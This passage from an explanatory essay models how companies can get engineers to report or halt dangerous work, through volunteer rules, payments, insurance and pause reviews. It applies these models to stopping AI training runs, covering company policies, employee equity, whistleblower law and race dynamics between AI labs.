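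Naming one person works badly if many engineers would refuse to act even when alone. Suppose a halt is worth only 0.5 to each of them. The named engineer acts only if her cost is below 0.5, which happens half the time, and the total payoff averages 1.13. In the open group, each engineer acts if her cost is below c*, where c* = 0.5(1 − c*)^4, or about 0.20. At least one of the five acts 68% of the time, and the total payoff averages 1.59. With costs spread evenly, naming one person gives the higher total only if a lone engineer would act at least about 80% of the time.

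Making someone responsible for a task does not change what she would lose by doing it. Battaglini and Palfrey illustrate this with a community that needs three of its ten members to give up an afternoon for an event worth 0.5 to each member. Everyone would agree beforehand to a random draft, because each member has only a 30% chance of being picked. But a member who would lose more than 0.5 by giving up the afternoon will refuse if picked.

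A company could punish a responsible engineer who failed to act, if it could later show that she knew of the danger. It could also reduce what she would lose by acting, for instance by having her report to the board instead of the project's manager. If that halved her loss in the second example, she would always act and the total would be 2.25. Protecting one engineer this way is easier than protecting five.

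#### Backups and rotation

The responsible engineer may be unreachable when the fault appears. Suppose again that a halt is worth 1, and that each engineer is unreachable 10% of the time. A backup who takes over only when the responsible engineer is unreachable reduces the chance of failure from 10% to 1%. But if the backup also takes over when the responsible engineer decides not to act, she can rely on him 90% of the time, so she acts only if her cost is below 0.1. The chance of failure is then still 9%. The company should therefore alert the backup only if the responsible engineer has not confirmed that she received the warning. It should also treat a failure to confirm while on duty as a breach of duty.

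If many engineers might refuse, however, it helps to pass the job down a list. Suppose a halt is worth 0.5 and the company asks the five engineers one at a time. The last acts if her cost is below 0.5. The fourth knows that the last will act half the time, so she acts only if her cost is below 0.25. Working backward, the first acts only if her cost is below 0.13. Even so, somebody acts 78% of the time, compared with 68% in the open group, and no two engineers duplicate work. This requires enough time for the company to go through the list before an accident.

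A permanent appointment puts the whole burden on one engineer. When a halt is worth 1, she gets 0.5 on average, compared with 0.76 in the open group, while each of her colleagues gets 1. If the five take turns instead, an engineer with cost c is on duty a fifth of the time and gets 1 − c/5 on average. In the open group she would get 1 minus the smaller of her cost and the cutoff of 0.28. Since c/5 is never above 0.2 and never above c, no engineer is worse off taking turns than in the open group.

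When engineers take turns, one who notices a fault on the last day of her turn has a reason to leave it for the next person. The company can prevent this by recording when each warning arrives and making whoever was on duty then responsible for it. But a manager who knows the rota may still schedule a risky step for a week when a compliant engineer is on duty.

When the danger is uncertain, naming someone also determines whose threshold for stopping applies. A company that wants few stops can name its least cautious engineer. Even a careful engineer will have only a fifth of the evidence unless her colleagues share theirs with her.

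### When somebody has to do the job

Once a project has stopped, somebody must lead the investigation, and the engineers may differ mainly in how well they would do it. Goldlücke and Tröger (2020), in *The Multiple-Volunteers Principle*, study tasks of this kind, which the group can neither delay nor leave undone. Whoever does the task bears a known cost, the same for everyone, and each member receives a benefit equal to that person's ability, which only she knows.

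The simplest rule is to ask for volunteers and draw one at random, or draw from the whole group if nobody volunteers. Goldlücke and Tröger propose setting a minimum number of volunteers. If enough members volunteer, one of them gets the task. Otherwise, it goes to a randomly chosen member who did not volunteer.

In their example, the average ability in a large group is 1, the highest is 5, and the task costs 3. Only members with abilities close to 5 volunteer. The task goes to a volunteer 45% of the time when one is enough, 69% when the rule requires two, and 89% when it requires ten. (The paper's own formula gives about 42% for the first figure.)

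Requiring more volunteers helps because they share the risk of getting the task. Suppose the rule requires one volunteer and nobody else has come forward. A highly able member who volunteers raises everyone's benefit from about 1 to 5, a gain of 4, but she is certain to bear the cost of 3. If the rule requires ten and nine others have volunteered, she produces the same gain with a one-in-ten chance of bearing the cost. Staying out also carries a risk, because if too few people volunteer, the task goes to someone who stayed out.

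The difference is greater for more unpleasant tasks. If the task costs 6, nobody volunteers when one volunteer is enough. By the same formula, a volunteer does the task about 19% of the time when the rule requires two volunteers, and about 73% of the time when it requires ten.

Small teams gain less from requiring more than one volunteer. Suppose five members have abilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the task costs 1. If one volunteer is enough, nobody volunteers, and the average ability of whoever does the task is 0.50. Requiring two volunteers raises that average to only about 0.55, while the ability of the best of the five averages 0.83.

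The rule also depends on members caring who does the task. Goldlücke and Tröger (2023), in *The Multiple-Volunteers Principle for Assigning Unpleasant and Pleasant Tasks*, point out that if people cared only about avoiding it, no rule without payment could get them to reveal what they know. A little altruism is enough to change this. If members differ in how much they mind the task instead of in ability, and each feels slightly bad when a colleague who minds it a lot has to do it, those who mind it little will still come forward.

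The organisation must be willing to follow the rule even when doing so looks foolish. If one excellent engineer volunteers when the rule requires two, the company has to give the investigation to somebody who did not volunteer. If the engineers expect the company to accept her anyway, one volunteer is in effect enough. Goldlücke and Tröger argue that urgency makes the commitment more believable, because the group has no time to renegotiate. They also examine a milder version that draws someone from the whole group when too few people volunteer. Under that version, nobody volunteers if the task is burdensome enough.

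The rule is for a task that must be done, so it cannot determine whether anyone will halt a project. If the company picks an engineer against her will, she can ignore the fault.

### Calling on volunteers only when there are enough

Battaglini and Palfrey designed a "volunteer-based organisation" for tasks that members can refuse. For example, suppose a project has five engineers, and its head will stop work only if two of them sign a complaint. An intermediary privately asks each engineer whether she is willing to sign. If at least two agree, the intermediary picks two of them at random to sign. If fewer than two agree, nobody signs.

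An engineer whom the intermediary picks knows that exactly one other person will sign, so the complaint succeeds only if she signs too. She is willing to sign if her cost is below the benefit. Unlike an escrow that releases every matching complaint, this scheme exposes no more people than necessary.

She may still refuse at the start, hoping that two others will agree. Her answer changes the outcome only if exactly one of her four colleagues agrees. The cutoff is therefore the cost c at which

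c × (chance that she must sign if she agrees) = v × (chance that exactly one colleague agrees).

Without the intermediary, she would bear the cost whenever she complained, so the left side would just be c. If a successful complaint is worth 0.5 to each engineer, the intermediary raises the cutoff from 0.21 to 0.32, the chance of success from 28% to 51%, and the total payoff from 0.58 to 1.10. The engineers do even worse without the intermediary if each expects the others to stay silent, because nobody gains by complaining alone.

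Battaglini and Palfrey assume that the task needs more than one person, but an organisation can use the same procedure when one person is enough to halt the project. The organisation asks who is willing and draws one name. The table compares this procedure with the earlier rules when there are five engineers.

| Arrangement | Nobody acts, v = 1 | Total payoff, v = 1 | Nobody acts, v = 0.5 | Total payoff, v = 0.5 |
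|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open group | 20% | 3.81 | 32% | 1.59 |
| One named engineer | 0% | 4.50 | 50% | 1.13 |
| Company asks each in turn | 0% | 4.50 | 22% | 1.83 |
| Company draws one volunteer | 11% | 4.27 | 23% | 1.83 |
| First best | 0% | 4.83 | 0% | 2.33 |

Drawing a volunteer is quicker than going through a list, but the company must not ask again if nobody agrees. Some engineers who would have agreed in the first round will wait if they expect a second one.

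A volunteer-based organisation can greatly improve a large group's chance of success. In one of Battaglini and Palfrey's examples, a group of 10,000 that needs about 500 participants succeeds more than 20% of the time with such an organisation. Without one, the chance of success is already zero in a group of 200 that needs only about 18. However, the earlier n^(2/3) limit on the required number of participants still applies to any scheme that leaves members free to refuse. An organisation that can force people to take part avoids this limit because it can draft as many as it needs.

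The scheme is simple enough that groups can invent it on their own. Battaglini and Palfrey cite laboratory experiments in which people who could talk before deciding whether to contribute came up with similar arrangements.

### Paying whoever acts

An employer can also pay people to act. Suppose a halt is worth 1 to each of the five engineers and the company pays 0.3 to everyone who acts. The cutoff rises from 0.28 to 0.42, and the chance that nobody acts falls from 20% to 7%. But on average about two engineers now act when one would be enough, and the company pays 0.62 in total.

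The company does better if it asks each engineer to state her cost, chooses the one who states the lowest cost to act, and pays her the second-lowest stated cost. An engineer then has no reason to lie. Suppose her true cost is 0.2. If she overstates it and is still chosen, she receives the same payment. If overstating it means she is no longer chosen, she loses a payment of more than 0.2. Understating it changes the outcome only when she is chosen for a payment of less than 0.2.

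The engineer with the lowest cost always acts, and the payment averages only 0.33. But the engineers could agree to state high costs. The scheme also fails if they don't know their own costs, for example because they can't tell how angry the manager will be.

The company should not charge the payment to the other four engineers. The one with the second-lowest cost would set a price that she helps to pay, so she would gain by understating her cost. A fixed fee of 0.067 from each of the five would avoid this, because nobody could change the fee by lying. The fees would cover the payments on average, but the company would have to make up the difference whenever a payment exceeded them.

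Goldlücke and Tröger note a simpler solution for when everyone has the same known cost and only ability is private. The organisation asks members how able they are, gives the task to the ablest, and repays that member's cost. Nobody then minds doing the task, and everyone wants the ablest member to do it.

#### When some engineers would lose from a halt

So far every engineer has wanted somebody to halt the work. Suppose instead that a halt is worth 40 to Ann and 10 to Ben, but would cost Carla 15, Dan 10 and Eve 5. The net gain is 20, so the company should halt the project, but each engineer has a reason to exaggerate their own gain or loss.

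Under a Groves scheme, named after the economist Theodore Groves, each engineer states what a halt is worth to her, and the project stops if the total is positive. If it stops, the company pays her the sum of the values the others stated, or charges her if that sum is negative. Her own gain plus this payment equals the whole group's gain, so she does best by stating her value honestly, which leads to the best decision for everyone.

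In the example, Ann pays 20, and the other four receive 10, 35, 30 and 25. The company therefore pays a net 80 for a decision worth 20. In a cheaper version, the company pays nothing and charges an engineer only if her statement changes the decision. Only Ann's does, because the others' values add up to −20, so she pays 20. This discourages exaggeration, but the person most worried about the fault has to pay for a halt that the whole group should want.

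The economists d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet showed how to make the payments balance. Each member pays for the average effect of her statement on the others, and the organisation calculates that average from the distribution of costs.

For two engineers with costs between 0 and 1, a halt worth 1 to each, and the lower stated cost deciding who acts, the calculation is short. If one engineer states a cost of r, her colleague acts whenever his cost is below r, at an average cost to him of r²/2. She pays him that amount, and he pays her an amount based on his own statement. If her true cost is c, she acts with probability 1 − r, so her expected loss from stating r is

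c(1 − r) + r²/2,

which is smallest when r = c. She therefore states her true cost. The pair reaches the full first best of 1.67, compared with 1.25 when they decide independently, and needs no money from outside.

The company must know the distribution of costs, and each engineer must expect the other to be honest. Battaglini and Palfrey also point out that such schemes do not let members refuse to take part.

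### When members can refuse to take part

An engineer with a cost of 0.8 expects a payoff of 0.69 under this scheme. If she could withdraw, her colleague would still act on his own and she would get 1. Any engineer with a cost above 0.18 would rather withdraw.

Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, study this problem in large groups, where a yes-or-no decision needs everyone's agreement and each person privately knows what she would gain or lose. Under mild conditions, if these values are independent, the chance of an efficient "yes" falls to zero as the group grows.

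For example, suppose a halt would cause each employee a private loss between 0 and 1, and the company would gain 0.7 per employee. The losses average 0.5, so in a large group the halt is almost certainly worthwhile. If the company needs everyone's consent and offers each employee 0.7, the chance that all accept is 17% with five employees and 3% with ten.

More complicated offers could do better than this, but the same limit would apply. In a large group, one employee's statement has little effect on whether the halt goes ahead, so each employee has a reason to claim a high loss. To prevent this, the company would have to pay almost everyone 1, the highest possible loss, which it cannot afford.

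Battaglini and Palfrey explain that the result requires the total benefit to be lower than the highest possible total cost. It therefore does not apply when one person's halt protects a whole team. If a halt is worth 0.5 to each of five engineers, the total benefit is 2.5, well above the highest cost one engineer could face. The result matters when a halt hurts everyone, for instance if the whole staff would lose a bonus.

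Even then, an employer does not usually need every employee's consent to stop a project. Employees also accept most rules when they take the job, before they know their cost from a particular halt. Under the balanced scheme for two engineers, an engineer who does not yet know her cost expects 0.83, compared with 0.63 without the scheme, so she would sign up. The limit matters again if employees can easily resign once they learn that their costs are high. It is more serious for partners in a joint project, who may each have the right to leave or to block a decision.

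### Rewards for stopping

When the danger is uncertain, a payment for acting may also cause false alarms. Suppose one engineer is responsible for the decision. She loses K = 10 if the project stops and H = 100 if a dangerous project continues. Stopping also has a personal cost, c, and the company pays her a reward, R. She stops if the probability of danger is above

(K + c − R)/H.

If R equals c, the reward offsets the engineer's personal cost and she uses her ordinary stop threshold of 10%. But the company does not know c. If c is 5 for some engineers and 45 for others, then without a reward they stop only when the probability of danger is above 15% and 55% respectively. In the earlier test example, that probability is 47% after a warning and 2.4% after a clean result, so the engineers with high costs ignore warnings.

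A reward of 10 lowers the two thresholds to 5% and 45%, so everyone stops after a warning and continues after a clean result. This works only if the reward is between about 8 and about 12.6. Below that range, engineers with high costs still ignore warnings, and above it, engineers with low costs stop even after a clean result. If the high cost were 60 instead of 45, no single reward would work for both groups.

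A reward is even riskier if any member of a team can claim it. Suppose half of all engineers have the low cost and the reward is 20. A random team of five then has a 97% chance of including at least one engineer who would stop any project to collect the reward. If only the first person to stop the project gets the money, engineers also have a reason to stop it before checking the evidence.

Rewards for stopping also weaken the effect of rewards for success, as payments for bad news did in Levitt and Snyder's model. Simester and Zhang (2010), in *Why Are Bad Products So Hard to Kill?*, find the same conflict in firms that keep developing products when they should know that demand will be low. Such a firm must either pay a larger bonus for success or let some bad products continue.

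#### The missing evidence

A company would like to pay only for justified stops, but it may never learn whether a project that stopped early was dangerous.

Suppose an engineer tests 100 projects, 10 of them dangerous, and stops those whose tests give a warning. On average she stops 17, of which 8 are dangerous and 9 are safe. A careless colleague who stopped 17 projects at random would catch only about 2 of the dangerous ones. If nobody investigates the stopped projects, their records look the same.

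The difference appears only among the projects that continue. About 2 of the careful engineer's 83 would be dangerous, compared with about 8 of her colleague's. The company could eventually tell the two engineers apart by counting accidents, but only after they happened.

### Insurance, proof and pauses

A company can instead insure an engineer against what she loses by stopping, pay her only if investigators confirm the danger, or let her pause the work until someone reviews it. The table shows how high the probability of danger must be before the engineer in the example acts.

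| Arrangement | Engineer with a personal cost of 5 | Engineer with a personal cost of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| No reward | 15% | 55% |
| Reward of 20 for any stop | always acts | 35% |
| Insurance for 80% of the personal cost | 11% | 19% |
| Reward of 40 if investigators confirm the danger | 12.5% | 46% |
| Pause followed by review | 3% | 14% |

Under each of the last three arrangements, both engineers act after a warning and neither acts after a clean result.

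#### Insuring the person who stops

Insurance pays more to those who lose more, so it avoids the main weakness of a flat reward. As long as it pays no more than the engineer lost, she cannot profit from a false alarm. But the company must be able to measure the loss. It can replace a bonus or pay for extra hours, but it may not know whether she missed a promotion because she stopped the project.

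The company must also avoid compensating her in full for a bonus she was unlikely to earn. Suppose a project is running late and has a 30% chance of finishing on time, which would earn her a bonus of 40. Her expected bonus is 12, so she gains 28 if the company pays her the full 40 for stopping the project. The payment should fall as her chance of earning the bonus falls.

Work on unprofitable projects also supports payments that decline over time. *Designing Deadlines* (Madsen, 2022) studies a firm whose expert adviser knows more about a project than the firm does and wants to prolong his employment. The best contract combines a deadline with incentive payments that shrink as the deadline approaches. One likely reason is that an adviser with less time left gives up less by ending the project. An earlier version, *Optimal project termination with an informed agent* (Madsen, 2016), describes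 the payment as a "golden parachute" and finds that the best contract ends some projects too early but none too late. A company worried about accidents would prefer to err in that direction, although the projects Madsen studies lose money and do not endanger anyone.

#### Paying for confirmed dangers

A reward that depends on proof is worth more to an engineer when she believes the danger is real. Suppose investigators confirm a real danger with probability s and never confirm a false one. If the probability of danger is p, she expects to receive p × s × R, so she stops when p is above

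(K + c)/(H + sR).

If s is 50%, any reward between about 34 and 1,000 makes both engineers respond to warnings but not stop after a clean result. With a reward for every stop, the range was only about 8 to 12.6. By requiring proof, the company can therefore pay generously without knowing anyone's cost.

If investigators can rarely confirm a danger once the work has stopped, the reward has to be much larger. With s at 5%, it must be at least about 340. The engineer bears her personal cost immediately and may receive nothing, even if she was right. She may also wait until the danger is easier to prove. The company could reduce both problems by insuring honest stops and adding a reward for confirmed dangers on top of that insurance.

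Investigations take time and money, so the company must also decide which claims to check. Erlanson and Kleiner (2019), in *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions*, derive the best rule for a decision-maker who cannot pay the members of a group but can check what they say. Each member can cast a plain vote for or against a change, or make a specific claim about what she knows. A plain vote has a fixed weight. A specific claim counts for more, but the decision-maker reduces its weight by the cost of checking it. The decision-maker checks a claim only if it changes the decision.

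For example, suppose a plain vote to stop counts as 10 and a plain vote to continue as −12. Two engineers vote to continue, and a third claims evidence worth 50, which would cost 8 to check. Her claim counts as 42, so the total is 18, which favours stopping. A plain vote to stop from her would have made the total −14, so her claim changes the result and the head of the project checks it. If she has lied, the project continues. If both of her colleagues had voted to stop, her claim would have made no difference and nobody would need to check it.

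In the main version of the model, a check always reveals the truth and places no burden on the person who made the claim. In practice, an engineer may dread an investigation, and investigators may miss what she saw.

#### Pausing first and reviewing afterwards

Erlanson and Kleiner's decision-maker can check claims before anything happens. If an accident could happen during the check, the work can pause first, as it did when the engineers compared their test results. Here a request from any responsible engineer pauses the project without a manager's approval, and a reviewer then decides whether to stop it permanently.

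The pause row in the table assumes that everyone loses 1 from a pause, that the engineer bears a fifth of the personal cost of a full stop, and that the review catches 80% of real dangers and never stops a safe project. If the project is dangerous, a successful review replaces a harm of 100 with a loss of 10. A pause therefore saves her p × 0.8 × 90, or 72p, on average. She requests one if p is above

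(1 + c/5)/72.

This is 3% for the engineer with the low cost and 14% for the one with the high cost. The company does not have to pay anyone or know either engineer's cost, and a false alarm causes a loss of 1 instead of 10.

How well the pause works depends on the review. In this example, one in five dangerous projects resumes after a pause, and the team may then trust the project more than before. Engineers will also stop requesting pauses if they expect the reviewer to lift them, so the reviewer should not be someone who loses a bonus when the project stops.

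A company can also agree in advance to pause work whenever an instrument reading passes a set limit. Nobody then has to volunteer, and the pause does not reveal who was worried. But the instrument detects only dangers that someone expected when setting the limit, so engineers still need the right to request a pause.

The rule must also say what happens if the review is late. If work resumes automatically after three days, a manager who wants to continue can withhold documents until then. If work stays paused until the reviewer decides, the manager has a reason to provide them quickly, but a cautious reviewer can stop the project by never deciding. The company could prevent this by keeping the work paused and passing the case to a second reviewer after three days.

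## Concerns and stopped training runs in AI companies

An AI company faces the five engineers' problem whenever someone on its staff suspects that a model in training has become dangerous. A training run is the computation that produces or improves a model. Thousands of chips adjust the model's internal numbers a little at a time over weeks or months. In some runs the model attempts tasks for a score, sometimes using software tools, so it can cause harm before anyone has decided to release it.

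Companies save copies of the model as training proceeds, so a pause destroys little finished work and mainly delays the project. If a run uses 50,000 chips that each rent for $2 an hour, a week's pause leaves about $17 million of computing idle, unless other projects can use the chips. Abandoning the run could waste everything spent on it, and a late release may lose customers to a rival. Continuing with stronger safeguards also takes resources. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power.

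No published model appears to cover an employee's decision to halt a training run. Models of volunteering, warnings and retaliation describe teams in general, and models of competition between AI companies usually treat each company as a single decision-maker. The companies' rules are partly public, but any conclusion about how an employee will behave under them is inferred from models of other settings.

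### Who may speak and who may stop a run

OpenAI publishes the most detail about stopping. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before outside customers get it. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Under the 2025 version of the company's safety framework, the advisory group made recommendations and OpenAI's leadership decided. Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting that framework.

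A single job is easier to stop than a whole programme. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that a researcher or an automated monitor can order a research job stopped, but that OpenAI has not said how often this happens or how many stops were false alarms. CIOL does not say whether a researcher can stop a colleague's job as well as her own. If she can, one person's action is enough, as in Diekmann's game; otherwise she has to persuade someone who can stop it.

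For concerns, OpenAI has had a published policy since October 2024, with a hotline that accepts anonymous reports.

Anthropic (2026) describes its main safety document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as a voluntary framework. In its list of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) says it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks that appropriate, even if the policy does not require it. According to the same list, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's board, has been able to request an external review of the company's risk reports since April 2026, and it must approve the reviewers. The list includes no power for the Trust to stop a training run.

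Anthropic also has a policy for employees who suspect that the company has broken the scaling policy. The 2026 version added reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, points out that the policy is not a complete whistleblowing policy, because Anthropic handles other misconduct under rules it had not published. AIWI also reports that employees can report anonymously through an outside service.

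Other developers have also made promises about stopping. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that eight of twelve companies' policies included conditions for halting development and nine included conditions for halting a release. Meta, for example, said in its policy that it would stop development if a model reached the critical risk threshold and the risk could not be reduced. Some companies, including Anthropic, have since replaced the versions that METR read.

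Such a promise commits the company but does not necessarily give any employee the power to carry it out. An employee who thinks the threshold has been reached still has to convince whoever makes the assessment. If the policy allows the company to pause but does not require it to, she usually cannot report a failure to pause as a breach.

### What an employee can lose

An employee at an AI company may receive much of her pay in shares, and a new employee typically earns the right to keep them over several years. Shares she has earned this way are "vested", and she normally loses the rest if she leaves.

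Suppose an employee has shares worth $4 million, half of them unvested. A pause would lower the company's value by 1%, which would cost her $40,000. An accident would halve its value and cost her $2 million. If she counts only money and nobody would punish her for demanding a pause, she prefers one when the probability of an accident is above 2%. But if she also has a 30% chance of being dismissed for demanding it and losing her unvested shares, she expects to lose another $600,000, and her threshold rises to 32%. Doubling her shares would not change the threshold, but faster vesting would lower it, to 8% if only a tenth of her shares were unvested.

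In May 2024, *Vox* reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose their vested shares. Such terms could deter people who resign over a danger, who might otherwise be the most willing to speak because they would normally escape further retaliation. OpenAI told current and former employees that it would not cancel vested shares, and released most former employees from the agreements.

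The following month, thirteen people who had worked at leading AI companies, most of them at OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to create an anonymous channel for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and to protect employees who go public after other channels have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough because it focuses on illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

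It is hard to say how much the letter achieved, because OpenAI had begun to withdraw the agreements before the letter appeared. The company later told a group of US senators that it had never cancelled anyone's vested shares. The senators had also asked whether it would give up other ways of penalising critics, such as excluding them from "tender offers", the occasional events at which employees of a private company can sell their shares. OpenAI repeated its promise about cancellation but did not address such exclusions. An employee whose shares cannot be cancelled may therefore still worry about whether she will be able to sell them.

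Confidentiality agreements can also keep an employee from learning that people at other companies, or in other parts of her own, share her concern. In the models where a lone reporter fears retaliation, this makes each person less willing to report first.

### What the law protects

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, has the most specific rules. It forbids developers of the largest models from punishing certain employees for reporting a danger, or using contracts that prevent such reports. The European Union relies on its general whistleblower directive of 2019, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that he tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late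 September 2026, and that it was still pending in November.

| | California's SB 53 | EU law | Proposed US Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors and former employees | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law on AI, or failure to respond properly to a specific danger |
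| Whom they may tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company who can deal with the problem | The company, the authorities and, in some cases, the public | Federal authorities, among others |

SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must update the person who made a report every month and summarise reports for its directors every quarter. Under the EU directive, a company has seven days to acknowledge a report and normally three months to respond. The directive protects someone who goes public if the authorities fail to act in time or if the public is in imminent danger.

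Congress may not finish with the US bill soon. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and supporters would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers from that month, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The bill has had support from both parties.

#### Dangerous but legal

Suppose a company's policy is to test a model for dangerous abilities before letting it use the internet during training. A manager skips the test to save a week. An engineer finds out and reports him.

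In California, the manager may have broken the law as well as the policy. METR notes that SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. But a company can leave some of its promises out of that framework. Anthropic, for example, published a separate document to comply with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, so breaching that policy does not automatically violate the law.

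If the manager broke only a voluntary policy, the engineer's protection under SB 53 depends on her job and on how serious the danger is. The law protects a safety specialist if she has reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That provision does not protect an engineer who maintains the chips, even if she discovered the problem. California's general whistleblower law covers all employees, but mainly for reports of illegal acts.

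EU law has a similar gap. Its whistleblower directive protects people who report acts that break EU rules or defeat their purpose, but not people who report a danger those rules don't cover. Developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice promise not to retaliate against workers who tell the EU's AI Office about systemic risks. The proposed US Act would protect workers who report a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger, whether or not that failure broke another law.

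These rules all protect people who disclose information, but none clearly protects an engineer who stops a training run without permission. She may be better protected if she raises a concern and lets the run continue than if she halts it and asks someone to check.

### Thirty people who reported wrongdoing

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines whistleblowing in other industries because evidence about AI whistleblowers is scarce. Beri and Baker knew of only one other paper on AI whistleblower policy. They chose 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers from the Government Accountability Project and Wikipedia. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. They used interviews, news reports and academic work to answer dozens of questions about each case.

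| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation they reported | At least 90% |
| Had an apparent moral motive | At least 87% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Harmed their career prospects | 43–57% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Reported anonymously | 13% |
| Received death threats | 13% |

The ranges reflect cases where the facts were unclear. Half the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside the organisation, but more than 80% made their last report to someone outside it. At least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Fear of retaliation, social pressure and doubt that anyone would act on the report each discouraged at least 40% of them.

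Beri and Baker recommend financial rewards, legal protection and anonymous channels for AI whistleblowers. They suggest paying whistleblowers 10–30% of any penalty that results from their report, as two US financial regulators do. But a company that breaks only its own policy, and no law, pays no penalty, so an engineer who reports a dangerous but legal training run would receive no such reward.

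The sample includes only people who spoke up and whose reports had an effect. Beri and Baker acknowledge this and tried to learn about colleagues who stayed silent, but the information they gathered was too sparse to publish. The high share of moral motives therefore does not show that moral people are more likely to speak, since silent colleagues may have been just as troubled by what they saw.

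The retaliation rate also doesn't measure the risk those colleagues faced. Suppose 100 employees would each face a 90% chance of retaliation, and another 100 a 30% chance. If 10 of the first group and 50 of the second speak up, about 24 of those 60 will suffer retaliation, a rate of 40%, although the average risk across all 200 is 60%. Well-known cases may instead overstate the risk, because newspapers are more interested in whistleblowers who lost their jobs than in those whose managers thanked them. With only 30 cases, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way on a figure of 60%.

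### When each company waits for the others

A halt that stops one company's training run may achieve little, because other companies can carry on. In 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support an international system for slowing AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the signatories did not think any company could slow down alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped with the wording. Employees there probably had less to fear from signing than from demanding that OpenAI stop a particular run, so their signatures are weaker evidence of how much they would give up than such a demand would be.

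Whether this is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how great the danger is. Suppose two companies would each lose 100 in a disaster, which can happen if either continues. If both stop, each loses 10. If only one continues, it gains 25 from its lead and the other loses 25.

When the probability of disaster is 20%, a company whose rival has stopped expects to gain 5 by continuing and to lose 10 by stopping, so it continues. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both companies would be better off if both stopped than if both continued. At 50%, a company that continued alone would lose 25 on average, so it prefers to stop if its rival does. If it expects the rival to continue, however, it continues too, because it would lose 75 by stopping and 50 by continuing. Above 35%, then, neither company wants to continue if the other stops, but each needs to be confident that the other will stop.

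#### When warnings look like tactics

A company may not believe a rival that says it has found a danger, since the rival would benefit if others slowed down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (ICML 2026) studies two laboratories that each have a private warning system. Each laboratory decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence.

In the model, laboratories fear losing their place in the race and therefore set their thresholds for action so high that even compelling warnings do not produce joint action. The paper calls this a hysteresis trap (hysteresis is a system's tendency to stay in a state after conditions have changed). A laboratory that discloses evidence selectively to make a danger look worse can also destroy trust in the evidence the laboratories share. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able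 to verify it.

The earlier test example, in which an honest warning implies a 47% probability of danger, illustrates the second result. If a laboratory runs that test but also invents a warning half the time when it has none, its rival puts the probability of danger at only 15% after a warning. A rival that stops only above 30% would then ignore every warning, including the real ones. If the rival could detect nine out of ten invented warnings, any warning it did not identify as invented would imply a 38% probability, and it would stop.

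#### When the danger is known but the stop is hard to see

In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms know exactly how the risk of disaster grows as the most advanced technology improves. Each firm decides when to stop developing, and once it stops, it can never restart. It keeps earning profits from what it has built, although its rival may erode them by continuing. The risk disappears only when both have stopped.

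A firm that treats its rival's technology as frozen at its current level will keep developing its own as long as the proportional gain in profit from a little more development is greater than the added risk of disaster. If another month would raise its profits by 3%, it continues if the added risk is 2% and stops if it is 4%. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where this gain and this risk are equal. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and, with no further reason to continue, will stop too.

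The result changes when firms learn of a stop only after a delay. Each firm then prefers to keep going until it confirms that the other has stopped, so they enter a war of attrition. If the delay is short enough, they still stop eventually, but they overshoot the earlier limit by an amount that depends on the average delay. For example, overshooting by three months at a risk of 2% a month adds about a 6% chance of disaster. If the delay is very long, there are equilibria in which both firms race until the disaster happens.

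Firms may also fear that a rival will never stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, every equilibrium ends in disaster when this fear is strong enough. When firms trust each other moderately, they may either stop immediately or race endlessly. Detecting a rival's stop somewhat faster can make outcomes worse, because waiting for proof that the rival has stopped becomes more attractive, but fast enough detection makes it worthwhile to stop first.

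The two models therefore suggest different remedies. Companies that doubt each other's warnings need a way to check the evidence, perhaps through an outside evaluator that both trust. Companies that agree about the danger need a way to confirm that a rival has stopped. Both may be necessary in practice, and checking may be difficult when a company keeps its best AI models secret. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies a race in which rivals can see a company's new capabilities only after a lag.

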